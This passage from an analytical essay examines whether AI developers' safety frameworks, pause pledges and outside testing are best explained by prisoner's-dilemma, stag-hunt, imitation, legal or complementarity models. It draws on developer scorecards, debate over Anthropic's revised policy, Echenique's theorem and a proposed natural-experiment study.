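The same companies became more willing to discuss a joint pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three made this conditional on other well-resourced companies stopping at the same time under verifiable terms, and none offered to go first. These statements are what we would expect from players in a stag hunt, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma could also make them without giving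 anything up.

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training in the autumn, after weakening their pledges. A modeller should therefore record pledges and actual pauses as separate practices, because a company can slow down without having promised to, and a promise it hasn't yet had to keep doesn't show what it would do.

### Two attempts to score developers

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged those results to get each company's overall grade on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.

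Stelling and colleagues looked only at the text of frameworks. They scored twelve of them from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This table shows both sets of results for the nine companies in the index.

| Developer | Institute's overall grade | Institute's grade for frameworks | Stelling and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
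| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | No framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No framework |

The grades are a poor measure of change over time. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, but the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, and xAI didn't answer the survey this time. In December's index, reviewers had already noted a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice.

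The framework scores are more useful for testing imitation. Across all twelve companies, they range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The score for adopting every peer's best practice was given earlier as 54%, but the paper's summary gives 51%. The difference comes from risk analysis and evaluation, one of four equally weighted parts, for which the summary gives 28% and the results give 39%. OpenAI's own score on that part is 28%, so the lower figure could be right only if no peer scored higher than OpenAI on any of its criteria.

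By either figure, companies didn't adopt some of their peers' ideas, even though those ideas need no new science. Any company could appoint an executive responsible for risk, yet the median score for this is 0%. Seven of the twelve also score 0% on internal audit, but ten score at least 50% for having a procedure to decide whether a model goes ahead. Companies may have copied the general procedure without the parts that would let somebody challenge management. They also differ in emphasis. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while most others don't.

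These scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, but a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, which still included the pledge to pause. G42 came third with 24%, but SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped to write G42's framework.

### The debate over Anthropic's revised policy

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, defended it in a detailed post. He argues that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also thinks the old policy set some goals that nobody could reach in time. For example, protecting models from the most capable states is not currently possible, so the old policy might have required a pause of several years.

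Karnofsky thinks a policy works best when its targets are ambitious but achievable. He credits Anthropic's old policy with making the company build stronger protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than it otherwise would have. If he is right, a policy can change what its own developer does even when rivals don't respond. None of the five explanations covers this effect.

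The old policy also gave Anthropic staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can report a high risk without automatically having to stop.

Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have followed, and they value the new risk reports. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding comparable transparency. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised to maintain minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

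Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic could see exactly what its rivals were doing, the two policies would often lead to the same safeguards, but when it can't tell, the new policy leaves the weaker ones in place.

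Karnofsky argues that developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a rival's pause, but they would all prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If some companies don't share that preference, they have nothing to gain from an agreement to slow down, and neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt describes them. They would then slow down only if their payoffs changed, for example through a penalty.

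### Which explanations fit each practice

| Practice | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fit poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Imitation and government requests at first, and law since 2026 | Prisoner's dilemma, because twelve companies kept a promise that carried no penalty |
| Publishing test results | Imitation at first, and law since 2026 | Fear of retaliation, because xAI's lapse didn't stop the others |
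| Outside testing before release | Mutual support or imitation | Legal compulsion in the United States, where such testing has mostly been voluntary |
| Pledges to pause | Prisoner's dilemma, or a commitment that needed every rival to be careful | Lock-in |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. A company gives up far less by publishing a document than by delaying a model, so it might keep a promise to publish even if it would break a promise to wait. The last row shows the clearest result, because all four companies weakened their pledges while keeping their frameworks.

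The three Chinese developers without frameworks are a useful exception. The Future of Life Institute found in December 2025 that Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents give these developers stronger accountability than Western companies have on some indicators. Legal compulsion explains this well, since the developers follow practices their government requires.

### Why the record can't settle the question

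Nine developers are too few for most statistical tests, and only five of them have frameworks. The order in which they act is also weak evidence. If four companies independently revise their frameworks because of the same event, each has a one in four chance of being first, so a company that seems to lead the others may have moved first by chance.

The events of spring 2026 fit more than one explanation. Meta and Google DeepMind both issued new frameworks within eight weeks of Anthropic's version 3.0, as we would expect if developers imitate each other. But California's law had just taken effect, and European enforcement was due in August. Anthropic's Mythos model had also found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, which gave every developer a reason to reconsider its safeguards. And Anthropic was not clearly the leader, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added language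 about competitors in 2025.

The laws partly codify what companies already did, so they aren't a fully independent cause of the companies' conduct. Companies also respond to laws before they take effect, so comparing conduct before and after the official date would miss the early response and understate the law's effect.

### Why two equilibria are weak evidence

Even if a modeller overcame these problems and showed that developers and evaluators have two stable outcomes, that wouldn't be good evidence of complementarity. *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique, 2001) proves that any game with at least two equilibria in which nobody randomises has complementarities under some ordering of the players' choices.

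He uses "complementarities" to mean that a player's best reply doesn't move down when others' choices move up. This is weaker than increasing differences. The earlier example with a third release rule satisfies it, even though no ranking of the rules gave increasing differences there. But "up" has a meaning only once the analyst has ranked the choices, since the game itself doesn't include a ranking.

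We can order the combinations of choices so that one equilibrium is lowest, another is highest, and the rest lie between them, unranked against one another. We then need to check only comparisons that involve the lowest or the highest combination. Both are equilibria, so each is the best reply to itself. The best reply to any other combination can't be below the lowest or above the highest. Best replies therefore never fall as choices rise.

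The earlier case of two rivals with *d* = 2 and *c* = 0.5 shows how little this requires. One developer waits and the other releases early, and each one's caution makes the other's less worthwhile. The game still has complementarities if waiting ranks above early release for the first developer and below it for the second. Under that ranking, when either developer moves up, the other's best reply also moves up, because the first developer's best reply to early release is waiting and the second's best reply to waiting is early release. The new ranking doesn't change the fact that each developer's caution discourages the other's.

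Even the prisoner's dilemma has complementarities. Echenique shows that a game with a single equilibrium generally has them if players who keep making best replies never cycle, and in a prisoner's dilemma they go straight to racing. Leaving aside ties in the payoffs, the only games with two players and two choices that lack complementarities are those where no pair of choices is stable, such as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

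Echenique concludes that "the predictive power of complementarities alone is very weak", but still considers them useful alongside other information. A modeller can fix the ranking in advance using something measurable, such as the number of days a developer waits for outside findings. Evidence about change also helps, because Echenique shows that some patterns of change are inconsistent with complementarities under any ranking. For example, when more waiting always counts as stricter, the model would be wrong if a grant that makes thorough testing more worthwhile reduced waiting at either the strict or the lax equilibrium.

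### Reading complementarity into the past

Political economists who compare countries' economic institutions have made a similar objection. In Crouch, Streeck and colleagues (2005), *Dialogue on 'Institutional complementarity and political economy'*, Robert Boyer writes that institutional complementarity "is observed only ex post", or after the fact. His example is Germany, where large firms had begun to put shareholders' interests first while workers kept their formal say in how firms were run.

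Boyer lists about ten interpretations. Germany's patient bank finance and its worker representation may have been compatible without ever supporting each other. Shareholder control and worker representation may conflict in ways that take years to appear. Or publicly funded early retirement may have reconciled them by making job cuts acceptable to workers. All of these fit the same evidence, and Boyer finds none entirely convincing.

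The weakened pledges to pause allow just as many interpretations. A modeller could say that pledges and outside testing never supported each other, that they did until competition increased, or that new laws took over the pledges' role. Each explanation is easy to construct now, and nobody had to commit to one in 2023.

Other contributors to the dialogue identify further mistakes. Colin Crouch argues that institutions complement each other when one makes up for what the other lacks, so similarity isn't enough. By that standard, similar frameworks at twelve companies are no evidence for the model. Peter Hall separates the effects of institutions from the reasons they exist. Even if thorough testing makes waiting more worthwhile, developers may have had another reason to start waiting. Wolfgang Streeck adds that most economic systems contain a good deal of slack, which lets badly matched institutions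 survive for years. The survival of a practice therefore doesn't prove that it fits the practices around it.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A better test needs a temporary event that changes evaluators' payoffs without directly changing developers'. For example, a foundation might pay evaluators for one year to test thoroughly whether models help with biological weapons, but pay nothing extra for testing whether they help with cyberattacks. Researchers could then compare the two kinds of testing at the same developers. A new law on outside testing or a change of chief executive would probably affect both kinds, so the comparison would remove much of its influence.

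The outcome is the share of releases that a developer holds back until outside findings arrive. Developers should give the researchers their planned release dates in advance, because findings might arrive before a release only because a well-funded evaluator finished sooner. They should also say which findings they are waiting for, since a delay for biology findings gives cyber testers more time too. These figures are invented.

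| Period | Held for biology findings | Held for cyber findings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| During the grant | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| After the grant, if waiting has locked in | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| After the grant, if it has not | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Each explanation predicts something different. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, they won't wait more even when biology tests are thorough. If a shared shock or a general law is responsible, both columns will rise. If developers imitate each other, one will start waiting and the others will follow, and they might continue even if evaluators go back to light tests. If waiting and thorough testing support each other, developers will wait more during the grant, and both developers and evaluators will stay strict after it ends.

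A gap that closes within two releases per developer after the grant ends would count against lock-in, but only if the grant had first moved both sides past their threshold shares. Otherwise, the model predicts that waiting will fade. Researchers should therefore measure both shares while the grant is running.

Habit could still explain a lasting gap. To rule it out, researchers would have to follow a developer that stopped waiting while the others continued, and see whether it lost customers or staff. The sample would also be small. If nine developers each made three major releases a year, the study would have 27 releases in each one-year period, which is probably enough to detect a gap of 40 percentage points but not one of 10.

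Researchers could more easily test whether publication has locked in if Congress suspended state AI laws for three years, as one draft bill proposes. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the European code requires signatories to file theirs with the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. If Congress suspended the state requirement without replacing it, American law would no longer require publication, but signatories would still have to file with the AI Office. Researchers could then compare the published frameworks with the filed ones, if the AI Office let them. If the published versions became shorter and vaguer while the filed ones stayed detailed, that would show that publication had depended on the law and had not locked in.
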